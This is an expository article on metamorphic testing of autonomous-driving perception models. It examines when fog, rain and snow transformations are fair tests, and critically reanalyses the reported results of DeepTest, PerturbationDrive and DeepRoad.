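# Realism and validity of transformed inputs in metamorphic testing of perception

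## When a changed image is a fair test of a perception system

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when the correct output for a given input is hard to determine. The tester runs the program on an original input and on a version changed in a known way, then checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. Engineers now use the method on perception systems, the parts of self-driving cars, drones and robots that turn camera images and other sensor data into a description of the surroundings, or directly into a command such as a steering angle. A typical test adds fog to a photograph of a road. The fog doesn't change the road's shape, so the steering angle should stay nearly the same. If it changes much, the tester reports a failure.

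When a steering model fails on an image with added fog, the model may be at fault. The image may also be an unfair test because the fog looks unlike anything a camera would record, hides the road altogether, or was added by software that also changed the bend in the road. Researchers have reported thousands of such failures since 2017, but it is much harder to establish how many would also happen on a real road.

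### Why perception has no answer key

Ordinary testing needs a test oracle, a way to tell whether an output is right, but many programs lack one. *Metamorphic Testing*, the technical report in which Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed the method, gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Checking the program's answer is about as hard as finding it. However, a tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. If the distance changes, the program contains an error. Chen and colleagues noted that this test does not work on a network with one-way links, where the return route may be longer.

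Perception lacks an oracle because nobody can write down concisely which output should follow from which input. *Certified Control* (2021) observes that engineers use machine learning for perception in autonomous cars for this reason. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of requiring a car to avoid every pedestrian in view. To check this requirement on an arbitrary image, the tester must know whether the image contains pedestrians and where they are, and a program that could determine this without mistakes would already have solved the perception problem. Nobody can specify which inputs are meaningful either. Any grid of colour values is technically an image, but few such grids make sense.

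People can label images by hand, and developers train steering models on road images paired with driving behaviour, but those labels do not cover new versions of the same road in fog, at dusk or in sleet. The correct steering angle for a single image is also hard to judge, which is why researchers turned to metamorphic relations for steering, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022). There is often no single correct angle, because a car can safely tolerate small variations, as Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepTest*.

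### The relation and its tolerance

Let f be a model that maps a camera image to a steering angle. Let x be an image from the road, the source input, and let T be a change such as added fog, so that T(x) is the transformed input. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should behave when the input changes in a stated way. For fog and steering it reads:

|f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the tolerance, in degrees. With ε = 5°, a model that gives 3° on the clear image and 6° in fog satisfies the relation, and one that gives 3° and 11° violates it. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) counts the failures of driving models this way, one for each frame on which the difference exceeds ε. Other relations require the output to change in a predictable way. For example, the sine of −x must be minus the sine of x, so a tester can check a sine function without a table of sines. *MultiTest*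 (2024), a method for testing systems that combine camera images with 3D point clouds, inserts an object into a scene and checks that the system returns the old detections plus the new one.

Someone must choose the tolerance ε, and that choice alone can change whether a test fails. Tian and colleagues note that a tight tolerance produces many false alarms, while a loose one misses real errors. *MultiTest* does not require strict equality because detected positions vary slightly from run to run, so an exact comparison would produce many false positives. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) classifies deviations as minor, small, moderate or large, and counts only moderate and large ones as violations. It leaves the thresholds to experts in the application, since a safety-critical system may need stricter ones.

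What does a violation prove? Suppose the correct angle y is the same for both images. The two errors together must then be at least as large as the gap between the outputs:

|f(T(x)) − y| + |f(x) − y| ≥ |f(T(x)) − f(x)| > ε

So at least one of the two outputs is wrong by more than ε/2. It may be the output on the clear image, if the fog happened to move the model's answer closer to the right one. A pass doesn't show that either output is right, because a model that always answers "straight ahead" satisfies every weather relation.

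The argument depends on y being the correct angle for both images. If the change T moves the correct angle from y to y′, a perfect model violates the relation whenever y and y′ differ by more than ε.

### Four causes of a violation

Sometimes the model is at fault, and the test has found the kind of error the tester was looking for. For example, thin fog is added to an image of a motorway, the lane markings stay clearly visible, and the steering swings 12° towards the next lane.

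A transformed image may also be one that the system could never receive. An early test generator put black holes into road pictures, and Zhang and colleagues objected that real driving scenes rarely contain them. If a model steers away from a crisp black square in a sunlit lane, it has behaved oddly, but in a situation that will not arise.

A transformation can unintentionally change the correct output. For example, an image generator might redraw a sunny road as a snowy one and turn a right-hand bend into a left-hand bend. If the model then correctly steers left, the test script records a failure. Tian and colleagues found a simpler version of this problem with rotation. After a 30-degree rotation, the correct steering angle depends on what the image now contains, so they report bugs only for changes that should barely affect the correct angle, such as small rotations, rain and fog. Zhang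 and colleagues warn that an image generator may drop trees or cars. A missing tree hardly affects the correct steering angle, but a missing car changes the correct output of a car detector.

The remaining cause is a condition outside the operational design domain (ODD), the stated roads, speeds, weather and light for which the makers designed a driving system. Suppose a firm builds a lane-keeping system for motorways in dry weather or light rain, and a tester feeds it realistic images of a blizzard. The snow hides the lane markings and the steering drifts. That may be worth knowing, since the system ought to hand control back to the driver, but it is not a defect in what the firm undertook to supply. A condition missing from the training data, however, may still be inside the ODD. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on sunny scenes, which will probably go wrong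 in rain. If the stated domain includes rain, the gap in the training data is the firm's fault and the violation is genuine.

In all four cases the tester sees only that two angles are too far apart. *Bug or not Bug?* (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) describes sorting faults from ill-fitting relations as entirely manual work, and shows that the difficulty arises even in a toy calculator. One relation is that adding the same constant to both inputs should leave the result unchanged. This holds for subtraction, but every addition test violates it, although the calculator adds correctly. Another is that multiplying both inputs by a constant above 1 should increase their sum, which it did in 99% of the tests, the exception being 0 + 0. The paper proposes a tool that searches test logs for such patterns and suggests where a relation does not apply. The exception "unless both are zero"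 is easy to state for numbers, but a fog test would need the exception "unless the fog hides the bend", which no simple rule about pixels expresses.

### Validity, realism and label preservation

A changed image can be valid without being realistic. For example, a tester might add a grey veil to a photograph of a road, equally thick over the car in front and the hills behind it. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, so no camera would record this image. It is unrealistic because it neither looks nor measures like what the sensor would record in the real condition. A person can still see that it shows a road in fog, curving gently to the left. The image is valid because it belongs to the inputs the system should handle, and it keeps its label, the output that was right before the change. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella,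 2022) makes the same distinction with a digitally altered dog, which can look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

Validity is the hardest of these notions to define. Ordinary software can reject invalid inputs, as a square-root function does with a negative number. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) point out that a neural network usually has no separate check and no error output, so it computes an answer for any input in the right format. A classifier of animal pictures will return the name of an animal even when given a photograph of a car. People therefore have to decide which inputs are valid, and researchers do this differently. Riccio and Tonella consider an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's domain. Dola and colleagues use a second network that learns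 what the training data look like, and they treat inputs it rates as too improbable as invalid. An image can meet the first criterion but not the second if a person can easily recognize it but it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data from which the model learned.

Suppose a transformation that adds snow to a road picture also makes the road bend the other way. The new picture is valid and may look realistic, but the transformation has not preserved its label. It would make a good test if somebody supplied the new label, whereas the metamorphic relation still uses the old one. Riccio and Tonella therefore speak of true misclassifications only where a valid input has also kept its original label.

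An unedited photograph of a road in a real blizzard is fully realistic, and the road curves as it does in summer. If a person can make out the road, the image is also valid on the human-recognition criterion. But it is invalid for a lane-keeping system whose makers limited it to dry weather and light rain.

Opinions differ on whether a cartoonish image of fog is a fair test of a driving model. A person could drive by that image, so a model that cannot has learned to rely on something other than the road. But the car will never encounter the image, and developers have limited time to chase failures. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) argue that tests should be realistic as well as label-preserving, because the tiny pixel changes of traditional attacks rarely correspond to realistic failures. Much of the disagreement goes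 away once it is clear what the test is meant to show. A failure on the cartoon is good evidence that the model is brittle but weak evidence that it fails in real fog, and a pass is equally weak evidence that it copes there.

### How many reported failures are genuine

Suppose a tool reports 100 failures of a steering model. Reviewers go through them and find that 80% are on valid inputs, and that 75% of those valid inputs keep their label:

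100 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 60

Of the 100 reports, 60 are genuine. The other 40 are false failure reports, violations caused by the test input or the relation rather than by a fault in the system. Twenty of these have invalid inputs, and in the other 20 the transformation changed the right answer. This count holds only if the reviewers also judged validity against the design domain. If they asked only whether a person could recognise a road, some of the 60 may show blizzards that the system was not designed to handle.

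The multiplication is correct only because the 75% is a share of the valid inputs. If 75% of all 100 inputs had kept their label, the number that were valid and kept their label could have been anywhere from 55 to 75.

Testers must also measure the shares of fair and unfair images among the reported failures, not among all the generated images, because violations are more common on unfair images. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 images, of which 950 are fair tests and 50 are not. The model violates the relation on 4% of the fair images, which gives 38 reports, and on 80% of the unfair ones, which gives 40. More than half of the 78 reports are false, although 95% of the images were fair. A good model can even get more false reports than a bad one. If the transformation flips a bend in the road but the relation requires the same steering, a model that follows the road violates the relation, while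 one that always steers straight ahead does not.

Unless someone checks that the changed images are valid, a count of failures is only an upper bound on the number of real ones. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) treats its own figures as upper bounds for edits that blend two pictures of different things in equal parts, because the blend has no single right label. Checking the images takes a lot of work. Dola and colleagues found many invalid inputs among the output of three published test generators, and they fear that developers who must sort through them will stop using the tools.

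Testers can reduce false reports by filtering the inputs beforehand, or by capping the strength of the effect at what people can still make out or what the design domain allows. But filtering can also discard valid inputs that expose genuine faults. If a filter removes all 40 false reports and 15 of the genuine ones, the remaining 45 are all genuine, so the results look excellent and nobody examines the 15 discarded faults. Riccio and Tonella found that automated validators rejected handwritten digits because the background was not fully black, though people read the digits without trouble.

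Human judges can also mistake rare scenes for unrealistic ones. In the evaluation of *AutoMT* (2025), a framework that edits driving scenes and tests driving systems on them, one rater marked a scene as unrealistic because pedestrians rarely appear in such a place. But they do sometimes appear there, and a driving system has to cope with pedestrians in unexpected places.

A stricter numerical cut-off will not settle which altered images are fair tests either. *TestifAI* (2026) measures how far altered images have moved from the originals with the kernel inception distance, which compares two sets of images in the feature space of a neural network. Images with equal scores included both recognisable and unrecognisable ones, and near the boundary some images with worse scores were easier to identify than images with better ones. Any cut-off on such a score will therefore accept some unrecognisable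 images and reject some fair ones. Strong combined effects are not a safe reason to exclude an image either, because bad weather and sensor trouble do occur together.

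## DeepTest: fog and rain laid over camera images

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first systematic automated tool for testing self-driving cars that run on neural networks. The tool alters photographs from a car's front camera to find images on which the steering model goes wrong. Its fog and rain are overlays, added to the pixels of an image without using the distances in the scene. These overlays produced most of the reported failures and drew most of the criticism.

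### Nine ways to change an image

Seven of the nine changes are simple operations with published settings. DeepTest changes the brightness by adding a constant between 10 and 100 to every pixel value, and the contrast by multiplying every value by a factor between 1.2 and 3. It blurs the image with four standard filters. The other four changes shift the image diagonally by 10 to 100 pixels, enlarge it 1.5 to 6 times, slant it sideways, or rotate it by 3 to 30 degrees. Tian and colleagues meant these four to imitate different camera positions and moving objects.

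Tian and colleagues made the fog and rain by layering several Adobe Photoshop filters on each photograph. They cited two tutorials from 2013, one on adding dramatic rain to a photo and one on mist in landscape pictures. They do not name the filters or give their order and strength, so readers cannot reproduce the effects from the paper alone. From the published pictures, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the fog was a dimmed photograph mixed with a smoke-like pattern, and that the rain was a group of lines added on top.

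DeepTest can also search for combinations of changes, applying two at a time and keeping the new image if it raises neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that respond strongly to the test images.

### The Udacity data and models

Udacity, an online education company, ran a contest in 2016 as part of its project to build an open-source self-driving car. Entrants had to predict a human driver's steering angle from camera images. The data came from real drives along El Camino, a road in California, and around Udacity's office. Oinar and Kim (2022), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*, count 101,397 training frames from three cameras and 5,615 test frames. They describe the weather and light as varied, whereas Zhang and colleagues list the Udacity recordings they used as sunny. The published code of Tian and colleagues uses two of the recordings, including the contest's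 final test set.

Tian and colleagues tested three entries:

- Rambo, which came second, merges the outputs of three convolutional networks. It works on the differences between consecutive frames rather than on the frames themselves.
- Chauffeur, which came third, extracts features from each frame with one network and passes those of the previous 100 frames to a second network with a memory.
- Epoch, which came sixth, is a single convolutional network. No trained version was public, so Tian and colleagues trained it themselves from its makers' instructions.

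### A tolerance taken from the model's own error

Instead of comparing the model's two outputs with each other, Tian and colleagues compare the output on the altered image with the human driver's angle for the original:

(y − f(T(x)))² ≤ λ · MSE

Here y is the driver's angle, f(T(x)) is the model's angle on the altered image, and MSE is the model's mean squared error over the original images. The tester chooses λ. Taking the square root of both sides shows that the relation allows the model an error of up to √λ times its root mean square error on the original images. At λ = 5, the value used for the paper's main results, the limit is about 2.2 times the root mean square error.

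This relation needs a recorded answer for every source image, which the Udacity drives supply. Comparing against that answer means a violation always shows an error on the altered image. But the model may have been just as wrong on the original, in which case the fog did not cause the error. This probably explains few of the violations, since the mean squared error was 0.41 on the altered images that violated the relation and 0.035 on their originals.

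Each model's limit depends on its own error, so a less accurate model gets a looser test. Tian and colleagues measured an error of 0.10 for Epoch and 0.05 for Rambo, so Rambo could fail on a deviation that Epoch was allowed.

The size of the limit in degrees is also unclear. The paper labels these errors as mean squared errors and lists 0.06 as Rambo's published result. But Udacity ranked entries by root mean square error, and Oinar and Kim give Rambo's score on that measure as 0.056, so the paper's figures are probably root mean square errors. A value of 1 on the paper's scale stands for 25 degrees, so Chauffeur's error of 0.06 would then allow a deviation of about 3.4 degrees at λ = 5. If 0.06 is a mean squared error, the limit is about 13.7 degrees.

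Tian and colleagues filtered the seven simple changes, counting failures only at settings where the model's average error stayed close to its average on the original images (within 0.03 in the main results). This removes settings such as large rotations, but also any setting that sharply raises the model's error on most images, even if the fault is entirely the model's. They did not apply the filter to fog and rain, reasoning that weather should leave the steering unchanged. In a later experiment, adding fog raised Epoch's error from 0.10 to 0.18, so the fog on those images would have failed the filter.

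### 6,339 reported failures

At λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours, distributed as follows:

| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 | 144 |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | 0 | 43 |
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 | 41 |
| Shift, enlargement, slant, rotation | 21 | 58 | 23 | 102 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
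| Combinations found by search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| All | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

Fog and rain account for 82% of the reports, and fog on Rambo alone for 65%. Raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts the reports for fog from 9,018 to 2,801 and for rain from 6,133 to 63. Tian and colleagues do not say how many foggy and rainy images they made, so the counts cannot be turned into failure rates. (The paper's text swaps the totals for fog and rain, but its tables agree with each other.)

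Rambo's input, the difference between consecutive frames, may explain part of its failure total. If the same smoke pattern lies over every frame, the subtraction cancels it and leaves a weakened motion signal. If the pattern changes between frames, those changes look like motion in the input. The paper does not report which happened. Either way, 4,112 failures on consecutive frames of one overlay are closer to one finding repeated many times than to 4,112 separate faults.

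Tian and colleagues checked the reports by hand and agreed on 130 false positives, cases in which the tool had reported an error although the model's steering was safe. Of these, 27 came from simple changes, 46 from combinations, 23 from rain and 34 from fog. The 130 false positives were 2% of all reports, and the 34 from fog were less than 1% of the fog reports. The authors call the check subjective and approximate. Its main limit is that they judged only whether the steering angle was acceptable for the picture, so an image of fog that no camera would record still counted as a genuine failure if the model steered badly on it.

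### The objection to the overlays

Zhang and colleagues, who were proposing their own image generator, objected in 2018 that DeepTest's fog does not thicken with distance. This fog is therefore harder than real fog for a model that relies on nearby lane markings, and easier for one that relies on the bend further on. The test can report false failures, and can also pass a model that would fail to follow the road in real fog.

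They found the rain even less convincing. Real rain usually wets the windscreen or lens and blurs the picture, but DeepTest draws lines over a sharp photograph. A model could fail on the drawn lines but cope with real rain, or handle the lines but fail when water smears the lane markings. They also criticized the black strips at the edge of shifted images. They argued that with such test images, one can't tell whether an error comes from a flaw in the model or from an inadequate test.

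Zhang and colleagues made this case by looking at a few pictures. They did not compare the overlays with photographs of real fog or run the models on such photographs, so they gave reason to doubt the reports but did not establish how many are wrong. Tian and colleagues had partly conceded the point, writing that their weather images might not be exactly reproducible in reality because of factors such as the position of the sun and the size of the raindrops.

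### What survives the objection

The 187 reports for brightness and contrast are the most credible. Neither change moves the road, so the driver's steering angle remains correct, and a camera that overexposes a scene produces a similar image. The strongest settings are still doubtful, because tripling every value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 turns all pixels above 85 pure white, and pale lane markings can vanish into pale concrete. All the published settings make the image brighter, so these reports cover glare and overexposure but not dusk. The 41 blur reports are credible for similar reasons, since a lens can be out of focus or smeared.

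The 102 reports for geometric changes are weaker evidence. When the road is shifted to one side of the image, the car appears to have drifted, so steering back may be the right response. The simple changes as a group also had the highest share of false positives acknowledged by the paper, at 8%. The 820 combinations are hard to use because the paper does not break them down by individual change.

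Where a person can still see the road, the 5,189 fog and rain reports show that the models are brittle, but not how the models would behave in real fog or rain, which is what the test was meant to find out.

Tian and colleagues also retrained Epoch on two thirds of a set of foggy and rainy images and tested it on the rest. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 on rain. But the training and test images had the same Photoshop effects and came from the same recording, so the model may only have learned to ignore that overlay.

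### Thirty-two perturbations and a limit set by eye

Overlays remain in use because they are quick to compute and work on any image. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, searched the literature and found 38 kinds of image change, including noise, blur, weather, colour shifts and drawn patterns. They inspected each by hand and kept those that preserve the scene's content and produce a valid driving image. They excluded rotation, slanting, mirroring and two methods based on generative networks. They also dropped one kind of blur because it took too long to compute during a simulated drive, which left 32.

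They increased each effect until they could no longer understand the scene, set the maximum strength just below that point, and divided the range into five equal steps. DeepTest had no such limit. The limit keeps the scene recognisable to a person, so the images are valid in that sense, but it does not make them realistic. The fog only lowers contrast and saturation, and its third level has no stated visibility in metres.

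Lambertenghi and colleagues ran a component-level test and a closed-loop test. The component-level test used SegFormer, a network that assigns every pixel to a class such as road or vehicle, on computer-rendered street scenes. They scored it by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true areas by their combined area, so 1 is perfect. In the closed-loop test, the system's outputs steer the vehicle and so determine its next inputs. This test used DAVE-2, a small network that here controlled both steering and speed. DAVE-2 drove ten roads at each of the five strengths in two simulators, one from Udacity and one for a model car called Donkey Car. A run failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds, so this test needs no tolerance in degrees.

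| Change | SegFormer, average score | SegFormer, worst strength | Roads completed, Udacity | Roads completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | – | 100% | 100% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 0.65 | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.65 | 90% | 52% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.29 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 0.56 | 30% | 96% |
| Random bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 0.21 | 96% | 100% |
| Shift | not tested | not tested | 20% | 64% |

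The most damaging changes in single-image tests were not always the most damaging in simulated driving. Scattered bright and dark pixels did some of the worst damage to SegFormer but hardly affected the driving. These are different networks with different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of driving in a loop, but it does show that a poor score on single images is a weak guide to whether another system will leave the road. Results also differed between simulators, with fog ending 23 of 50 drives in Udacity's and 5 of 50 in Donkey Car's. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute such gaps to the way each simulator moves the car, though they also trained a separate DAVE-2 for each.

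Lambertenghi and colleagues criticise DeepTest's image shifts as unlikely to correspond to realistic driving scenes. They still shifted images in their own lane-keeping test, where this caused the most failures in the Udacity simulator. Some of those failures may come from the test rather than the model, because a shifted image gives the model wrong information about the car's position.

The rendered scene in the SegFormer test also exists with fog added by the rendering software, which allows a rare comparison between the overlay and fog made another way. SegFormer scored 0.365 on the rendered fog, between the overlay's average of 0.56 and its worst value of 0.29. The overlay could therefore be made about as harmful as the rendered fog, but only at the right strength, which a tester without the rendered version would not know.

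Retraining gave firmer evidence than in DeepTest because Lambertenghi and colleagues trained on transformed images and tested on the simulators' own weather. SegFormer's score in rendered fog rose from 0.365 to 0.520, and DAVE-2 went from completing 14% of the roads in simulated fog to 57%. However, retraining also added new scenes and roads, and DAVE-2 improved from 64% to 78% in clear weather too, so some of the gain may come from the extra driving data.

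### PerturbationDrive

The same group released its software as a library, and *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes an extended version. Three assessors now independently set a maximum strength for each still-image effect, then agree on a final value. They judge whether a person could still confidently infer an appropriate driving action from the image, which suits a steering test better than judging whether the scene is understandable. The default set leaves out changes that remove the road or turn the picture upside down.

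The extended version addresses part of the 2018 criticism of rain. It can overlay moving rain, snow or smoke from video clips and simulate drops that settle on the lens and slide across the view. The effects continue smoothly from frame to frame, which matters for models such as Rambo that use changes over time. But the library still works on finished camera frames, so that it can run with any simulator, and it does not use distances to thicken the fog. The strength of the video overlays follows a fixed opacity scale, from 20% to 100%, instead of the assessors' judgement.

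PerturbationDrive can test a model on stored images or change the camera frames during a simulated drive. In its simplest closed-loop mode, it strengthens an effect step by step until the car fails. This shows the tester the weakest level that causes a failure, which is more useful than a count of bad frames. Leonhard and colleagues also checked that DAVE-2 could complete ten roads with unaltered images, then ran 2,450 simulated drives on those roads, covering 49 effects at five strengths. They ranked the effects by severity so that a search can look for the most damaging combinations of road and effect. They do not report failure rates.

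Some options make failures more likely than they would be on a real road. The library can place raindrops over the parts of the image the network relies on most, and let them drift from there. Where real drops land doesn't depend on the network, so a failure under targeted drops shows what can happen in the worst case. Only a run with randomly placed drops can indicate how often ordinary rain on the lens would cause failures.

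## DeepRoad: snow and rain generated by a neural network

Snow is harder to add to a photograph than fog because it gives the road, the verge and the trees new textures, and no simple rule for changing pixels can produce them all. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to redraw whole road scenes. Their tool, DeepRoad, was by their account the first to test driving systems with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. DeepRoad includes a validator that checks whether a camera image resembles the training data closely enough for a driving model to handle it, but the validator rejects nearly all real images of snow and rain, the weather that the generator imitates.

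### How the generator redraws a scene

DeepRoad adds snow to sunny road images with UNIT, an image-translation network from 2017. UNIT needs only two unrelated collections for training, one of sunny images and one of snowy images. This is useful because few pairs of images show the same stretch of road from the same position in both sunshine and snow. UNIT is based on the assumption that a sunny and a snowy picture of the same scene share one underlying description, a list of numbers called a latent vector.

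It has two encoders and two generators. Encoder E₁ turns a sunny image into a latent vector, and E₂ does the same for a snowy image. Generator G₁ turns a latent vector into a sunny image, and G₂ turns one into a snowy image. To add snow to a sunny frame x, DeepRoad encodes it as sunny and decodes it as snowy:

T(x) = G₂(E₁(x))

Training adjusts all four networks together to reduce three kinds of error:

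- The reconstruction loss is the difference between a frame and its own decoded version, so G₁(E₁(x)) should be close to x.
- The adversarial loss comes from two further networks, the discriminators, which try to tell generated images from real ones. It pushes G₂ towards images that pass for real snow.
- The cycle-consistency loss is the error after a round trip from sunshine to snow and back, so G₁(E₂(G₂(E₁(x)))) should be close to x.

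The cycle-consistency loss encourages the generator to keep the road where it was, because the generator must be able to recover the sunny frame from the snowy one. But no part of the training compares the bend in the snowy image with the bend in the original. In principle, a network that mirrored every road when adding snow and again when removing it would satisfy all three losses. The generated images therefore need to be checked afterwards to see whether the steering angle is still correct. Zhang and colleagues printed pairs of images for readers to compare, and judged that the shapes of the roads and trees were preserved.

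### One video for each kind of weather

The sunny images came from the Udacity recordings. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames of heavy snow from one YouTube video and 1,000 frames of hard rain from another. They skipped near-identical frames, removed by hand those in which wipers crossed the windscreen, and reduced all the images to 320 by 240 pixels. Of the two videos listed in their preprint, one shows a drive through snow in Greenville, North Carolina, early on a January morning. The other is titled "Rain on a car roof 1 hour ASMR", which suggests that it was made for the sound.

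A network trained on one video can't separate the weather from everything else in that video. The discriminator rewards images that look like the footage from that morning in Greenville, including its light, roadside and camera characteristics. Zhang and colleagues note with approval that one of their snowy images has a dark sky and light on the road in front of the car. If a model steers differently on such an image, the cause may be the darkness rather than the snow.

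DeepRoad acknowledges that it has no objective measure of realism. It considers the Inception Score, which rates generated images by running them through a network trained to classify photographs, but cites work showing that the score gives little useful guidance when comparing generators. It also warns about missing trees and cars, because it cannot control what the generator leaves out.

### The inconsistency counts

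Zhang and colleagues tested three models from the Udacity contest. Autumn first computes optical flow, the apparent motion of points between frames, and feeds it to a convolutional network. Chauffeur is one of the three models from the DeepTest experiments. Rwightman's design is not public, but the test needs only the model's outputs. The table gives the number of frames that violate the relation at each of four tolerances.

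| Weather | Model | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

These counts cannot be converted to failure rates because Zhang and colleagues do not say how many frames each count covers. They list two Udacity test recordings, of 15,212 and 5,614 frames. The snow count for Autumn is larger than 5,614, so it cannot come from the second recording alone.

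Autumn's count for rain is 5,279 at every bound. Each count includes all frames beyond its bound, so no rainy frame changed Autumn's angle by more than 10 and at most 40 degrees. Over the same range, Chauffeur's count fell by 90% and Rwightman's fell to zero. This could happen if the generated rain pushed Autumn's output to some fixed extreme value, and Autumn's snow counts, which fall only slightly, fit that explanation. But a fault in the test could produce the same counts, for instance if the optical-flow step failed on some frames and the network received meaningless input. A copying mistake is also possible, although the preprint and the conference paper give the same four figures. Zhang and colleagues do not comment on the repetition.

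DeepRoad suggests that Autumn does badly because it makes no use of earlier frames. That is hard to reconcile with Autumn's use of optical flow, which compares one frame with another. Autumn may instead have the problem that Rambo may have had with DeepTest's fog. The generator redraws each frame separately, so the texture of the rain may change between frames and appear as motion in the optical flow. In that case, the failures would come from the generator rather than the rain. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the 5,279 failures, like Rambo's in fog, are probably closer to one finding than to thousands.

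Zhang and colleagues also use the counts to rank the models by robustness. Rwightman ranks first, although it placed below the other two in the Udacity contest. But a model that responds weakly to the image will look robust under this relation, whether or not it steers well. A comparison with the human driver's angles, as in DeepTest, would have shown whether Rwightman's steering was also accurate.

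### A validator that rejects real rain

DeepRoad's second component is meant to run in the car and uses a criterion from learning theory to decide whether an input is valid. A model can be expected to work on images drawn from the same distribution as its training data, so an image that is unlikely under that distribution is invalid. Nobody can calculate this probability directly for photographs, so Zhang and colleagues use distance to the training images instead.

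The validator passes each image through VGGNet, a network already trained to classify everyday photographs. It records the responses of one layer's filters, which describe the image's content, and computes a matrix G = F·Fᵀ from a later layer, where each row of F holds one filter's responses across the image. Each entry of G measures how strongly two filters respond together, summed over all positions, so G captures texture but not where things are. The validator joins the two sets of numbers and reduces them to three numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images differ most. It then averages an image's distances to its 100 nearest training images and rejects the image if the average exceeds a threshold.

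Zhang and colleagues tested the validator on 600 sunny, 600 rainy and 600 snowy frames, comparing them with a sample of 600 training frames. At a threshold of 2.5, it rejected 100% of the rainy frames, 85% of the snowy frames and 21% of the sunny ones, so about 126 ordinary sunny frames would have set off a warning. They chose the threshold after seeing how the distances were distributed.

The separation between weathers may be partly due to the cameras. The sunny frames came from the same Udacity project as the training frames, whereas the rain and snow frames came from YouTube videos shot with other cameras in other places. Zhang and colleagues did not include a sunny YouTube video, which would have shown how much of the distance was due to the weather. They also applied the method to images in batches. The component analysis takes new and training images together, and they balanced the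 two groups because a single new image would hardly influence the result.

DeepRoad's generator and validator are hard to reconcile. If the generator worked perfectly, its rain would be as far from the training data as real rain, so the validator would reject all of it, and every reported failure in rain would be on an invalid input. If the validator accepted the generated rain, the images would resemble sunshine by DeepRoad's own measure. Nobody knows which is true, because Zhang and colleagues ran the validator only on real frames, to be sure that the images were authentic. Running it on the generated frames too would have taken little effort and provided the measure of realism that they lacked.

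DeepRoad's two halves can be reconciled because they serve different purposes. Zhang and colleagues intended the generated images for testing before release, to show developers which conditions the training data lack, and the validator for use on the road, where it would prompt the driver to take over. On this reading, the inconsistency counts describe what the models would do without a validator. Even so, people easily recognise a wet road, so the images would be valid if human recognition were the criterion, and Zhang and colleagues state no design domain that would exclude them.

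The validator is also a weak predictor of failure. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared it in the Udacity simulator with their own detectors, which learn to reproduce normal images and raise an alarm when they reproduce a new one badly. They ran 72 simulations with three driving models on three tracks, with night, rain, snow and fog increasing and fading as the car drove. DeepRoad's code was not public, so they wrote their own version and gave it five times as many training images. With thresholds set for a false alarm rate of about 5% in normal conditions, DeepRoad's validator warned of 172 (33%) of the 526 stretches of driving that led to a crash or an exit from the road. The best of their own detectors warned of 405 (77%), with slightly more false alarms in the changed conditions (12% against 10%). *DeepGuard* (2021), a later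 monitor, also outperformed DeepRoad's validator in simulation. Many images that are close to the training data by DeepRoad's measure therefore still precede a failure.

### Should steering stay the same in snow?

DeepRoad's metamorphic relation assumes that the correct steering angle depends on the road and not on the weather. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues call the strict form of this relation "too strong to be practical", so they add a tolerance. But a tolerance doesn't help if heavy snow changes the correct angle by more than the bound, or makes steering the wrong thing to examine.

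The effect of speed on steering can be estimated with a standard formula. In a steady bend of radius R, the front wheels must turn by roughly

δ = L/R + K · v²/(gR)

where L is the distance between the axles, v the speed, g the acceleration of gravity, and K the extra angle the car needs as it corners harder. Take a bend of 200 metres, a car with L = 2.8 metres and K = 2°, and a steering wheel that turns 15 times as far as the front wheels. At 90 km/h the driver holds the steering wheel at about 22 degrees. A driver who has slowed to 54 km/h because of snow holds it at about 15. The difference of some 6 degrees is below DeepRoad's smallest bound, so on gentle bends the assumption holds well enough.

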